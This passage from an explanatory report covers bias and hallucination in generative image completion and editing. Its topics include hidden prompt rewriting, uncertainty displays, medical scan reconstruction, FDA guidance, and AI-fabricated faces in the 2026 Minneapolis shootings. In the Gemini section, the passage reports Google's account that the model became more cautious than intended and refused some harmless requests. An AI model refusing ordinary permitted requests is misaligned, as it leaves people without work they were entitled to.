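A written description can do part of the same job in an editor that accepts only one picture. Seo and colleagues tried this on 500 cases from their audit. Gemini 3.0 Flash described the skin tone, face shape, eyes, nose, lips, hair and distinctive features in each original portrait. The researchers put a short version of the description before the edit request, such as an instruction to keep the person's "deep brown skin with warm undertones". They avoided racial labels, which might trigger stereotypes, and kept the editor and its settings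 the same.

The results by race cover only FLUX.2-dev, with about 24 image pairs per group. On the five-point scale for changes of race, where 1 means no change, scores fell by 1.48 for Black people, 1.23 for Indian people and 0.06 for white people.

These figures can't all be average falls over the whole sample. FLUX.2-dev's mean score before the change was 1.62, so it could fall by at most 0.62 before reaching the bottom of the scale, but the falls for the seven groups, which were about the same size, average 0.87. The gender figures have the same problem, with an average fall of 0.52 from a mean of 1.41. The appendix repeats the numbers without resolving this. Seo and colleagues may have averaged only over pictures that had changed, but they don't say so.

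The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because human raters also saw less change in identity with the descriptions. But edit success also fell by 0.43 points on average, and weaker edits will change fewer faces by accident. To separate the two effects, an auditor should compare race changes among equally successful edits.

Relying on descriptions also leaves the extra work to the people for whom the editor performs worst. White users can leave them out and lose almost nothing. Seo and colleagues therefore want editors to preserve identity by default.

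When a photograph is blurred, the description of the person has to come from someone who knows them or from a clearer picture. If an AI model describes the blurred face, it will fill the gaps from its own prior and pass the guess on as an instruction.

### Hidden prompt rewriting

Developers of text-to-image systems can steer the output by rewriting the user's request before the image model receives it. For "a doctor", the system might add "a woman" half the time. This method needs no retraining and can work for any group the model can draw. It fails when the system adds variety to a request that already specifies who should appear.

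Google's Gemini failed in this way in February 2024, whatever the exact mechanism was. In *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*, Morris (2024) reported that critics including Elon Musk had called the company "woke" over pictures that misrepresented the race of historical figures. These included racially diverse German soldiers from 1943. Google paused Gemini's ability to generate images of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

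In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Raghavan (2024), then a senior vice president at Google, wrote that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people but had not allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. He also wrote that the model had become more cautious than intended and refused some harmless requests. He did not say whether the tuning worked by rewriting prompts.

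In the terms used for photographs, Gemini treated a settled detail as an open one. Google's target may have been reasonable for a request for "a doctor", but it should not have applied to one that named a time, a place and an army.

Hidden rewriting continued after that episode. All three systems in the 2026 study by Urman and colleagues rewrote prompts, and their American default appeared in the rewritten versions, so rewriting can add a skew as well as remove one. The tool by Nizam and Davis instead lets the user choose the target mix, and a user who can see and change the rule can also notice when it doesn't fit.

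Developers can test a rewriting rule with pairs of requests. In each pair, one request doesn't determine the person's group ("a soldier") and the other does ("a German soldier in 1943"). The rule passes only if it produces the target mix of groups for the first request and doesn't change the second.

### Choosing a control

| Cause of the skew | Control to try first | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
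| The training data contain few people from a group | Collect more varied pictures and retrain | Rare traits that nobody labeled, and a search that amplifies any remaining majority |
| The encoder drops features that the generator can draw | Balanced batches, a contrastive loss and a classifier penalty | Faces the generator can't draw, and attributes outside the training labels |
| The generator's free output is skewed, and retraining is impossible | Shift the latent vectors | Restoration of a particular photograph |
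| The search or output rule favors the majority | Posterior sampling, checked on a problem with a known answer | Any imbalance in the prior |
| The sampler is accurate, but the developer wants equal success rates | Group weights | Matching the population when one group is a majority, and groups without labels |
| An editor changes details that the original shows | Training to preserve identity, with written descriptions as a stopgap | Weaker edits, if the control makes the editor more timid |
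| A rewriting program adds the skew | Show users the rewritten prompt, or remove the rule | The image model's own defaults |

### A before-and-after test

A correction can help the group it targets but harm another. The developer should therefore run the same test on the old and new versions and include groups the correction was not meant to affect.

1. Set the target population and the largest acceptable harm to any group before looking at results.
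2. Use photographs that played no part in training the model or choosing the weights.
3. Include every group in the original audit, some combinations such as old Asian women, and visible items such as glasses and headscarves.
4. Run both versions on the same inputs, with the same number of seeds.
5. Score the outputs with a classifier that the correction did not use, and have people check a sample from each group.
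6. Report each group's group-change rate and share of the outputs, along with image quality and, for editors, edit success.

Testing both versions on the same inputs makes the comparison more precise. Suppose the old version changes the group of 60 out of 200 people and the new version changes the group of 40. If the new version fixes 30 of the old errors and makes 10 new ones, the error rate falls by 10 percentage points, with a margin of error of about ±6. Two separate samples of 200 would give a margin of about ±8.

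The other groups need at least as many photographs as the group the developer is trying to help. With 200 people and the same number of switches, a measured change of zero would still be consistent with a rise of 6 points. Reducing the margin of error to ±3 points would take about 850 people per group.

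## Showing users the alternatives

Even a well-corrected system often fills in details that the input leaves open, and a single sharp picture gives the user no sign of this. The system can instead return several completions, a range of values for each pixel or attribute, or a picture with the uncertain parts blurred.

### How many completions a user needs to see

If an alternative has probability p, n independent draws from the posterior will all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The table includes the 1 in 3 and 1 in 8 chances of group B from the 1,000-person example.

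| Probability of the alternative | Missed by 5 draws | Missed by 20 draws | Missed by 100 draws | Draws needed for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 13% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 8 |
| 1 in 8 | 51% | 7% | under 0.1% | 23 |
| 1 in 50 | 90% | 67% | 13% | 149 |

The last row describes a real case. Cohen, Bahat and colleagues (2023), in *From Posterior Sampling to Meaningful Diversity in Image Restoration*, covered the eyes in a portrait and used the inpainting method RePaint to fill them in. None of ten completions showed glasses, but when they made 100, about two did.

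These figures assume that the program samples the posterior accurately. Some samplers produce outputs that match the input but vary too little, as *Twist Flow for Inverse Problems* (2026) found for one competing method. *Provable Diffusion Posterior Sampling for Bayesian Inversion* (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) proves error bounds for a sampler, and these bounds hold even when several distinct answers fit the input.

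### Choosing completions that differ

Few users will look through 149 pictures. Cohen and colleagues therefore generated 100 completions and tried three ways of picking five to show.

- Clustering sorts the completions into five groups of similar pictures and shows one from each. Several of the five can still be versions of the most common answer.
- Uniform coverage gives unusual completions a higher chance of selection. It can leave out the most common answer altogether.
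- Farthest-point selection starts with a random completion, then repeatedly adds the one that differs most from those already chosen.

Raters recruited online found the sets chosen by farthest-point selection the most diverse. In a second test, they judged whether any of five pictures closely resembled another completion from the same model. They found a match about 60% of the time, whether the five came from random draws, clustering or farthest-point selection, so the more diverse sets covered the likely answers about as well as the others.

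Making 100 pictures to show five is slow. Cohen and colleagues also generated just five at once, pushing each picture away from the one most like it at each denoising step. Raters judged these sets more diverse than ordinary ones in 70% of super-resolution comparisons and 60% of inpainting comparisons, and picture quality was at least comparable.

A deliberately varied set no longer shows how likely each answer is. If one of the five faces wears glasses, a viewer may infer a 20% chance when the model's probability is 2%. A developer can fix this by matching each of the 100 completions to the most similar of the five faces and printing each face's share under its picture.

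The choice of distance measure also affects which five pictures the user sees. For faces, Cohen and colleagues compared features from a network trained to recognize attributes such as smiles, hair color and glasses. An attribute that those features don't capture, perhaps a headscarf, would have little influence on the selection.

### Ranges for each pixel

A system can also return one picture with a range of possible values for every pixel. *Image-to-Image Regression with Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification and Applications in Imaging* (Angelopoulos, Kohli and colleagues, 2022) shows how to guarantee such ranges by conformal calibration, which widens a model's rough ranges until they contain enough of the true values in examples with known answers.

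1. Train a network to output a predicted value for each pixel and two rough distances, one below the prediction and one above.
2. Run it on n degraded pictures that played no part in training and whose originals are available.
3. Multiply all the distances by one number, λ, and measure what share of the true pixel values fall outside the ranges.
4. Add a safety margin of √(ln(1/δ) / 2n), where δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky set of calibration pictures.
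5. Use the smallest λ for which the total stays within the allowed error, α.

Suppose α and δ are both 10% and there are 1,000 calibration pictures, so the margin is 3.4 percentage points. For one pixel, the network predicts a brightness of 120, with rough distances of 10 below and 15 above.

| λ | True values outside the ranges | With safety margin | Range for this pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 14.0% | 17.4% | 110 to 135 |
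| 1.4 | 8.0% | 11.4% | 106 to 141 |
| 1.6 | 6.5% | 9.9% | 104 to 144 |
| 2.0 | 4.0% | 7.4% | 100 to 150 |

Of these four, the developer would choose 1.6. With only 100 calibration pictures, the margin would be 10.7 points and no λ would pass, so Angelopoulos and colleagues used a tighter formula in their experiments.

The method works with any network, and the ranges can reflect what the input already determines. When the researchers enlarged microscope images of a fly's brain, the ranges shrank to zero at every fourth pixel because the input contained those values.

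The guarantee covers only the average over all pixels and all pictures. If the ranges contain 98% of the true values for the 800 people in group A but only 58% for the 200 people in group B, the developer can truthfully report 90% coverage overall. Angelopoulos and colleagues warn that the ranges can also systematically miss the hardest pixels within a picture and still satisfy the guarantee. To check for this, they sort pixels into four classes by the width of their range and compare the miss rates.

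An auditor should compare miss rates between groups of people in the same way. If they differ, the developer can calibrate λ separately for each group and then use the largest value for everyone, since the system may not know which group a blurred face belongs to. With the margin above, this takes at least 116 labeled pictures per group, and many more to get usefully narrow ranges. The calibrated guarantee still holds only on average. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2024) note in *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* that a guarantee for each individual photograph is generally impossible.

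### Why pixel ranges can hide a different person

A separate range for each pixel doesn't show how the pixels vary together. If a pixel on the cheek and one on the forehead each have a range of 80 to 200, the skin could be dark in both places, light in both, or dark in one and light in the other. A user can't tell from the ranges whether the alternatives are two different people or one person in uneven light. *Uncertainty Quantification via Neural Posterior Principal Components* (Nehme, Yair and Michaeli, 2023) gives the example of an object's edge. The whole edge could shift, but a map of separate pixels shows only an uncertain band around it.

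Newer work has not removed this limit. *QUTCC* (2025) adapts the calibration to different parts of the picture and gets narrower ranges, but still treats pixels one at a time. *Dual Flow* (2026) maps how much each pixel varies across six completions of a partly masked face, and finds more uncertainty around details such as the eyebrow. If an alternative has a 1 in 8 chance of appearing in each completion, there is a 45% chance that all six will miss it. *Annealed Langevin Posterior Sampling (ALPS)* (2026) makes the same kind of map from 100 completions, which are much less likely to miss a rare alternative, but the map still gives only one number per pixel.

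### Showing which attributes are uncertain

*Semantic uncertainty intervals for disentangled latent spaces* (Sankaranarayanan, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2022) presented an early method for showing users alternative versions of an attribute. It uses StyleGAN2, an image generator in which some internal numbers each control one attribute, such as age or hair color. A network estimates a range for each number from the damaged picture, and StyleGAN2 draws a face at each end of the range. A user might see the same child with a slight smile and with a broad one.

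The ranges cover at least 90% of the attributes on average, so with ten attributes they could miss age every time and still meet that guarantee. The researchers also calibrated the ranges on generated faces, because nobody knows the true internal numbers for a real photograph. The guarantee therefore applies to the faces the generator produces, among which some groups may be rare.

Nehme and colleagues trained a network to output the average completion and its principal components, the patterns of pixels changing together that account for most of the variation. A user can add or subtract a pattern to see a whole feature change. *Principal Uncertainty Quantification with Spatial Correlation for Image Restoration Problems* (2023) adds calibrated ranges to such components. But a few components often account for only a small part of the possible error. Also, if the alternatives are two distinct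 faces, the image halfway between them is a blend of both.

Posterior trees handle distinct alternatives better. *Hierarchical Uncertainty Exploration via Feedforward Posterior Trees* (Nehme, Mulayoff and Michaeli, 2024) describes a method that puts the average completion at the top of a tree and splits it into branches, each with a picture and a probability. With three branches at each of two levels, the user can narrow nine outcomes to one by making two choices. When most of a handwritten digit was hidden, the first split separated a 7 from a 9. When the method colored a black-and-white portrait, the branches differed in background, hat color and skin tone.

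During training, the program compares each original with the branches, adjusts mainly the closest one, and then does the same one level down. The finished network produces a tree in about 7 milliseconds. Building a similar tree by sorting 100 RePaint completions takes 457,000 runs of a network instead of one. The two were about equally accurate for hidden mouths, but RePaint did better for hidden eyes.

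The branch pictures are still averages, so those near the top can look unrealistic. The probabilities are also not guaranteed to be accurate, and they depend on the training data. The portraits came from CelebA-HQ, a dataset of mostly white faces, so a low probability for a dark-skinned branch may reflect who was in the dataset.

### Calibrating the answer to a specific question

More recent methods calibrate the answer to a question about the picture. Wen and colleagues developed one for medical scans in 2024, but it would work the same way for a question such as whether a person wears glasses.

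1. Make many completions and have a classifier score each one for glasses. Suppose the middle 90% of the scores run from 0.15 to 0.40.
2. Do the same for 99 calibration photographs, and measure how far the score of each original falls outside its own range. Originals inside their range get a negative number.
3. Sort these 99 numbers and take the 90th smallest, say 0.10.
4. Widen the new range by that amount at both ends, to 0.05 to 0.50.

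The widened range contains the score that the classifier would give the original at least 90% of the time, averaged over photographs. This holds even if the sampler produces too little variety, because the calibration step widens the range to compensate. It also holds if the classifier is inaccurate, so if the classifier fails to detect rimless glasses, the range will reflect that error.

Another problem is that ranges calibrated separately for several attributes may not all hold at once. If five ranges each hold 90% of the time and their errors are independent, all five hold together only 59% of the time. *Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (Wen, Ahmad and Schniter, 2025) calibrates the ranges jointly so that they all hold at once with a chosen probability, and balances them so that no attribute gets a needlessly wide range. The paper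 tests this method on synthetic data and medical scans, so its performance on faces is unknown.

### When to leave a region unfilled

If the alternatives differ on something important, the system can decline to choose. *Image Super-Resolution with Guarantees via Conformal Generative Models* (Adame, Csillag and Goedert, 2025) describes a method for producing a mask that shows which parts of an enlarged picture a user can trust. The method needs only a model's outputs, so outsiders can apply it to a commercial product.

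In one version, people compare calibration pictures with their originals and mark the differences that matter to them. The guarantee limits the probability that the trusted area of a new picture contains any difference they would mark. In the published examples, this limit was 18.7%, and the masks still rejected large areas. The tests used photographs of landscapes, buildings and food, not portraits. The calibration pictures must resemble the pictures users will submit. If half of them came from a different population, the proven limit would roughly double.

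*Trustworthy Endoscopic Super-Resolution* (Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu, 2026) lets the user set the size of error that counts as a failure and the share of failures that the mask may miss. In one test on surgical images, a failure meant a pixel error of about 8% of the brightness range or more. The masks covered 2.7% of the image when they could miss 10% of failures, and 4.0% when they could miss 5%. Many pixel errors below 8% could still add up to an important change in a face, so this kind of mask is unsuitable for deciding whether a completion shows the right person.

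A refusal threshold can treat groups unequally. Suppose a system refuses whenever the less likely group has a probability above 20%, and otherwise outputs the more likely face. Of the 1,000 photographs, it refuses the 360 that look B-like and completes the other 640 as A. It is right for 560 people and wrong for 80, all from group B. Nobody in B gets a correct face, although the error rate among completed pictures is only 12.5%. With a threshold of 10%, the system would refuse all 1,000.

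A workable rule for a photograph could be as follows.

1. Before looking at any output, list the details that matter for the intended use and the largest acceptable probability of an alternative for each.
2. Make enough completions to test that limit. For a limit of 5%, 59 completions have to agree, because an alternative with a probability of 5% would escape 59 draws only about 5% of the time.
3. Confirm with the earlier tests of what the input settles, since a sampler with too little variety will also produce agreement.
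4. If a detail fails, leave that region as blurred as the input, label it as undetermined, and ask for another photograph or video frame.
5. Report refusals and errors separately for each group.

In scanning, the equivalent of asking for more evidence is taking more measurements. A 2024 method by Wen and colleagues does this until the range of answers to the question is narrow enough, and in 2025 they provided a guarantee for the final round.

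Someone still has to list the details that matter. In the method by Adame and colleagues, the annotators' marks determine what counts as an error for every later user, while Silva-Rodríguez and Konukoglu let the practitioner set the error level. The people in the pictures have no role in either method. The organization that will rely on a picture is best placed to write the list, because it knows which decision depends on the picture. But it should ask the people affected which errors they would consider serious, since someone restoring a family portrait may accept an invented eyebrow but not a missing headscarf.

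### Whether people read the displays correctly

There is little evidence on what viewers conclude from seeing alternatives. In the study by Cohen and colleagues, raters judged how varied a set looked, how good the pictures were and whether a set contained a match, but not how likely each alternative was. The work on ranges, trees and masks mainly measures coverage, width, accuracy and speed, which don't show what a viewer concludes.

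A developer could test this with photographs whose originals are available. One group would see a single completion, another would see five varied completions, and a third would see the same five with their shares printed underneath. Everyone would estimate the chance that the person wore glasses, and the developer would compare the answers with how often glasses appeared in the originals. If the second group answered 20% for portraits where the true rate was 2%, the varied set would have avoided the false certainty of a single completion but led people to overestimate the rate tenfold.

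## Judging completed medical scans

Radiologists already diagnose patients from images that a model has partly filled in. An MRI scanner collects its measurements one after another, so hospitals shorten the scan by skipping some of them. In CT, which uses X-rays, a lower dose of radiation is safer for the patient but makes the measurements noisier. *Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025) describes less radiation and shorter scans as the driving force of medical imaging over the past two decades. A reconstruction model makes up for the lost information with patterns from its training scans.

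The training scans determine the prior. If they come mostly from healthy people, the model gives tumors a low probability. If they come from one hospital or one type of scanner, the model may fill in details that fit that hospital's patients or that scanner's settings.

### Tumors that depend on the training mix

In *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018) gave the clearest early demonstration that the mix of training images can determine whether a finding appears in a generated scan. They trained models to turn one type of MRI image (FLAIR) into another (T1), which shows the same brain with different contrast. They used 1,700 images from a synthetic brain-tumor dataset, half of them with tumors, and kept 300 for testing. They trained three kinds of model at each of 11 shares of tumor images, from 0% to 100%.

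- CycleGAN learns from unmatched images. Its outputs have to resemble the T1 training images, and a second network has to be able to turn them back into the FLAIR originals.
- A conditional GAN learns from matched pairs, and its discriminator sees the FLAIR image next to the T1 image.
- A plain network also learns from matched pairs but only minimizes the difference at each pixel.

The more tumors CycleGAN's T1 training images contained, the more often a separate classifier found tumors in its outputs. CycleGAN removed tumors from brains that had them when it was trained only on healthy T1 images, and added tumors to healthy brains when it was trained only on tumor images. The conditional GAN was more stable, but its pixel errors still changed with the training mix. The plain network was the least affected and failed clearly only when its training data contained no tumors.

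The plain network's success suggests that the FLAIR images contained enough evidence to preserve the tumors. CycleGAN was therefore doing more than filling in missing details, which is what a face model does with a tiny thumbnail. Its training rewarded outputs that matched the overall mix of target images, even when that meant contradicting the input.

Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature, since nobody would deliberately train a medical model on tumor images alone. Their classifier, which stood in for a doctor, was right on only 80% of test images. Image translation also differs from reconstruction, where a program can check its output against the scanner's measurements. Cohen and colleagues conclude that doctors should not interpret translated images without tools to verify the translation.

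False structures have since appeared in reconstruction too. Some entries in a 2020 public competition on accelerated MRI added brain structures that did not exist. Granstedt and colleagues also cite a 2024 clinical report by Bosbach and colleagues, in which a model inserted a false sign of cartilage damage into a joint scan. These cases show that the errors occur outside synthetic experiments, but not how often they occur or how much the training mix contributes.

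A better training mix would not help with some translations between scan types. A PET scan, for example, shows activity in the body but does not contain the information needed to work out a CT image. Granstedt and colleagues advise against using generative models for such tasks.

### Errors that look like anatomy

*Hallucinations in medical devices* was written by five employees of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. It defines a hallucination as a plausible error and calls it "impactful" if it harms the device's performance on a task and "benign" if it has no significant effect. An obvious streak across a scan can also do harm, but it is not a hallucination because it does not look plausible. A benign hallucination can become impactful if another doctor uses the same image to answer a different question.

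How plausible an error looks matters because doctors catch obvious ones. Suppose a conventional method makes 20 serious errors per 1,000 scans and radiologists notice 18, while an AI method makes 10 and radiologists notice four. The AI method halves the number of errors but triples the number that go unnoticed, from two to six.

Granstedt and colleagues therefore recommend testing how well people or programs perform a medical task with the images, such as detecting or measuring a lesion. The test cases should have diagnoses confirmed by follow-up. One task is not enough, because a change that helps with one task can make another harder. They also warn that no existing remedy, including limiting the model to the null space, prevents hallucinations completely.

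Standard image-quality scores are a poor substitute for such tests. In *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations*, Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026) found that tiny changes to the input can trigger false structures in MRI scans, and that these scores do not reliably detect them.

### Comparing scans patch by patch

*sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, by four FDA researchers, presents scanning Fourier ring correlation (sFRC), a tool that finds suspicious parts of an image. It needs a reference image, which a conventional program makes from a full set of measurements of the same patient.

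1. It cuts the reference and the AI image into matching patches, 64×64 pixels for CT and 48×48 for MRI.
2. It splits each patch into spatial frequencies, from broad shapes (low) to fine edges (high), and groups similar frequencies into rings.
3. For each ring, it calculates how well the two patches agree.
4. It finds the frequency at which agreement first drops below a fixed level, 0.5 for CT and 0.75 for MRI.
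5. If that happens at or below a second limit, the hallucination threshold, it flags the patch.

The agreement in ring q is:

FRC(q) = Σ F₁F₂* / √(Σ|F₁|² × Σ|F₂|²)

F₁ and F₂ are the frequency components of the two patches, the star marks a complex conjugate, and the sums run over all components in the ring. The result is 1 for identical patches and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Broad shapes nearly always match, and noise nearly always makes the finest details differ, so the tool checks whether the patches start to differ early in the range between them.

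To set the hallucination threshold, the researchers start with known hallucinations. If agreement in three of them drops at 24%, 28% and 31% of the highest frequency, they set the threshold just above 31% so that the tool flags all three. For CT, the researchers marked false plaques, indentations and distortions after consulting a medical officer. This first gave a threshold of about 34%, which they lowered to 32% and which still caught all three types. For MRI, they tuned the tool on one scan to match the hallucination maps of Bhadra and colleagues, then tested it on four others.

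The table shows how many patches the tool flagged. In the CT test, two AI models enlarged scans that the researchers had shrunk to a quarter of their width and height. In the MRI test, three methods worked with a third of the measurements.

| Test images | Method | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CT, smooth | SRGAN | 451 of 12,032 (3.7%) |
| CT, smooth | SR-WGAN | 502 of 12,032 (4.2%) |
| CT, sharp | SRGAN | 787 of 12,032 (6.5%) |
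| CT, sharp | SR-WGAN | 901 of 12,032 (7.5%) |
| MRI, all measurements | Conventional | 2 of 196 (1%) |
| MRI, a third of measurements | Conventional | 60 of 196 (31%) |
| MRI, a third of measurements | Neural network trained on adults | 43 of 196 (22%) |
| MRI, a third of measurements | Hand-written prior | 42 of 196 (21%) |

All the CT images show one patient, and the smooth and sharp versions differ only in the filter used to make them. SRGAN was trained on smooth images, so its higher rate on sharp ones may come from the unfamiliar filter, but sharp images may simply be harder to restore. The rate also rose, from 37% to 39%, with plain interpolation, which learns nothing from training data.

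Those high rates for interpolation also show that the tool flags blurring and lost detail as well as invented anatomy. Some flagged errors could mislead a doctor. SRGAN showed one loop of bowel as two, and it made some fat resemble air, which radiologists look for even in small amounts. SR-WGAN had better image-quality scores than SRGAN but more flagged patches, though some of the extra flags may be false alarms.

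The neural network and the children's MRI scans came from Bhadra and colleagues' earlier experiment. A medical officer helped review the flagged patches, and nearly all contained some anomaly, such as thickened gray matter or a missing groove in the brain's surface. The neural network did better than the conventional method given the same measurements, but much worse than a full scan. As in the earlier experiment, it was no better than the hand-written prior.

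The tool cannot check a new patient's fast scan because there is no full scan of that patient to compare it with. Its error rates are unknown. It missed some false structures, and the five CT images used for tuning came from the same patient as the test images. A hospital can use it to choose regions for an expert to inspect, but not to certify that the remaining regions are correct.

### Differences by sex, age and race

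*Unveiling Fairness Biases in Deep Learning-Based Brain MRI Reconstruction* (Du, Xue and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a model reconstructs some groups' brain scans better than others'. The reconstructions were closer to the original scans for women than for men, and for young adults than for older adults. The differences were statistically significant but small. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, young adults' scans averaged 0.876 and those of people over 65 averaged 0.867.

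Balancing the training data did not close the age gap, which was still 0.877 to 0.867. Older adults were the largest age group in the original data, so a shortage of them is an unlikely cause. Du and colleagues suspect differences in anatomy, since brain volume varies with age and head size with sex. They had no data on race, and note that gaps this small may not matter clinically.

*Evaluating the Impact of Medical Image Reconstruction on Downstream AI Fairness* (Wohlrapp, Bubeck and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such gaps affect diagnosis by giving reconstructed images to diagnostic AI models. The researchers added simulated noise to chest X-rays, restored them with three kinds of model, and had a classifier look for 12 conditions, which made 36 comparisons each for sex, age and race. The "gap" in the table is the largest difference between groups in how often the classifier flags people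 who have a condition, or people who don't.

| Attribute | Gap grew significantly | Gap shrank significantly | No significant change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 8 | 0 | 28 |
| Age | 4 | 8 | 24 |
| Race | 0 | 0 | 36 |

Chance alone would produce about two significant results in 36 independent comparisons, with increases and decreases equally likely. Eight significant increases and no significant decreases for sex are therefore hard to dismiss as chance, even though the comparisons are not independent because they share patients. Most changes were modest, but some reached about 5 percentage points, as large as the average gap between the sexes before reconstruction.

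The result for race is much less informative because the margins of error were large and some significant changes appeared when Wohlrapp and colleagues left out the smallest groups. They found no significant change by sex or age on MRI scans of brain tumors, but that dataset had no race labels. Whether reconstruction treats racial groups equally remains largely untested.

Giving every subgroup equal weight in further training reduced the median increase in the sex gap from 24% to 11%. But the diagnostic models had larger gaps of their own, so Wohlrapp and colleagues recommend correcting those gaps first. The two models usually described as generative, a GAN and a diffusion model, changed the gaps slightly less than a simpler network did.

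As noise increased, a standard image-quality score for the X-rays fell by 9%, but the classifier's overall measure of diagnostic accuracy changed by only about 1%. The decline was slightly larger for subtle conditions, with the measure for lung lesions falling from 0.79 to 0.77. These results are encouraging for the 12 conditions tested, but they provide little evidence about rare diseases, and no radiologist read the images.

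### What the US regulator asks for in 2026

The FDA regulates medical software whether it runs on its own or inside a scanner, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the agency has authorized more than 1,000 AI-enabled devices, most of them for radiology. Wohlrapp and colleagues report that more than 80 reconstruct images.

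The FDA's main advice for these devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is still a draft. It contains nonbinding recommendations on what a manufacturer should submit before selling a device. Faegre Drinker's *FDA makes draft guidance available on lifecycle management and marketing submission recommendations* lists the topics, which include labeling, risk assessment, data management, validation and performance monitoring. The draft also includes a sample model card. Taylor (2026) reported in October, in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, that the agency had made finishing the guidance a top priority for the next 12 months.

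The American College of Radiology asked the FDA to add AI image reconstruction to the draft, because reconstruction can affect both image quality and diagnosis.

Separate guidance on generative AI is at an earlier stage. In August, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how to assess the risks of devices that use it, evaluate the devices before sale and monitor them afterwards. RAPS's *GenAI*, from a professional society for regulatory staff, reports more than 500 comments in response. The FDA plans to draft the guidance during the same 12 months.

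The FDA's guidance on updates is already final. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) explains that a manufacturer can describe planned changes in advance and then make them without a new application for each one. A reconstruction model can therefore change after a hospital has tested it, so the hospital should ask the manufacturer to announce every update.

### An acceptance check for a hospital

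FDA authorization does not show how a model performs on a particular hospital's patients and machines, so the hospital could run the following check before relying on it.

1. **Set the limits.** List the tasks for which doctors will use the images, and decide how many lost or invented findings are acceptable for each. Ask the manufacturer which ages, diseases, scanners and settings the training data covered.
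2. **Make matched scans.** For MRI, take full scans and delete some of the measurements in software. For CT, add simulated noise to standard-dose scans, which spares patients a second dose. Include some real fast or low-dose scans, because simulations may miss problems that occur in practice.
3. **Test radiologists' readings.** Have them read both versions of each scan several weeks apart, in random order and without knowing which is which. Compare their findings with confirmed diagnoses, and count lost and invented findings separately.
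4. **Add rare findings.** Among 1,000 consecutive scans, a lesion with a frequency of 1% will appear in about ten. A model that erased all ten would still be right about the lesion in 99% of scans. The hospital should therefore add confirmed cases from its archive, along with children and patients with unusual anatomy. If the model loses none of 60 such lesions, its true loss rate could still be as high as 5%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300 cases.
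5. **Report results by sex, age and race.** If radiologists detect a disease in about 90% of the people who have it, measuring the difference between two groups to within 5 points takes about 280 patients with the disease in each group. Few hospitals have that many, so they may need to pool their results.
6. **Keep the unprocessed data.** Store the scanner's measurements and let radiologists open a conventional reconstruction next to the AI image. If an important finding appears in only one of them, they should order another scan or a different test. The conventional image is not automatically right, since it also had many flagged patches in the MRI test above.
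7. **Repeat the check.** Run it again after a software update, a new scanner or a change in scan settings.

If the software reports calibrated ranges for a measurement such as tumor size, the hospital should also check how often those ranges contain the value measured on the full scan.

The hospital can approve the model for some tasks and reject it for others. It might accept faster MRI for tracking a large, known tumor but require full scans when doctors are looking for small new ones.

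## Judging completed images in policing, courts and news

Police, courts and newsrooms often have only one recording of an event that nobody can repeat, whereas a hospital that doubts a reconstructed scan can scan the patient again. A wrong completion can lead people to suspect someone who was never there.

### Two altered pictures from Minneapolis

On January 7, 2026, a masked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agent shot and killed Renee Good, a 37-year-old US citizen, in Minneapolis. Users of the social network X asked Grok, xAI's chatbot, to remove the agent's mask in frames from a bystander's video. Grok filled in the hidden part of the face. According to NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026), an unmasked picture was circulating within hours, along with the name Steve Grove.

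At least two men with that name had nothing to do with the shooting. One was the publisher of the Minnesota Star Tribune. The other, who owned a gun shop in Springfield, Missouri, told the fact-checker PolitiFact that he had never been to Minnesota. Strangers attacked him on Facebook, he lost his personal account there, and Meta quickly rejected his appeal (Tuquero, 2026, *Viral AI images spur false claims about ICE agent*).

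Neither article establishes where the name came from. Tuquero writes that the gun shop owner resembles the man in the generated pictures, so the resemblance may have started the rumor or only made it more convincing. In either case, the resemblance would have been poor evidence, because if an invented face resembles one adult man in 100,000, it resembles about 1,300 men in the United States, and the agent may not be among them. Several news outlets named a different man as the agent. Details that Vice President JD Vance gave about an earlier incident matched a court filing that named this man.

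Hany Farid, who studies digital images at the University of California, Berkeley, told NPR that AI enhancement tends to hallucinate facial details. He wrote that the result can look clear and still be "devoid of reality with respect to biometric identification". He was describing enhancement in general. A mask is an especially hard case because the video shows only a rough outline of the agent's mouth and jaw under the cloth, so Grok had to fill in the rest from its prior.

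The pictures Tuquero collected differ from one another, and in one the agent is smiling. His face stayed covered in the video, so the smile must be invented. The pictures may come from different frames, so their differences do not reliably show how much the output varies between runs on the same input. Neither article reports a change in the agent's apparent race or age, so the case adds no evidence on demographic skew.

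Later that month, federal agents in Minneapolis shot Alex Pretti, and people shared an AI-sharpened frame from a genuine video thousands of times online. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) found that a kneeling officer had lost his head and hands, a leg had merged into a gun on the ground, and a boot had turned into something like a jagged rock. Officials disagreed about whether Pretti had been brandishing a gun or whether officers had already taken it from him. Hands and guns were therefore the details that mattered, but the video was too blurry at that moment to show them.

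### Police photographs

Police have made similar mistakes with their own pictures. In September 2026, the sheriff's office in Martin County, North Carolina, posted an AI-altered image to help identify people connected to a speedway break-in. It then withdrew the image, and Sheriff Drew Robinson announced that the office would stop using AI to enhance photographs of suspects (Weston, 2026, *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence to enhance*).

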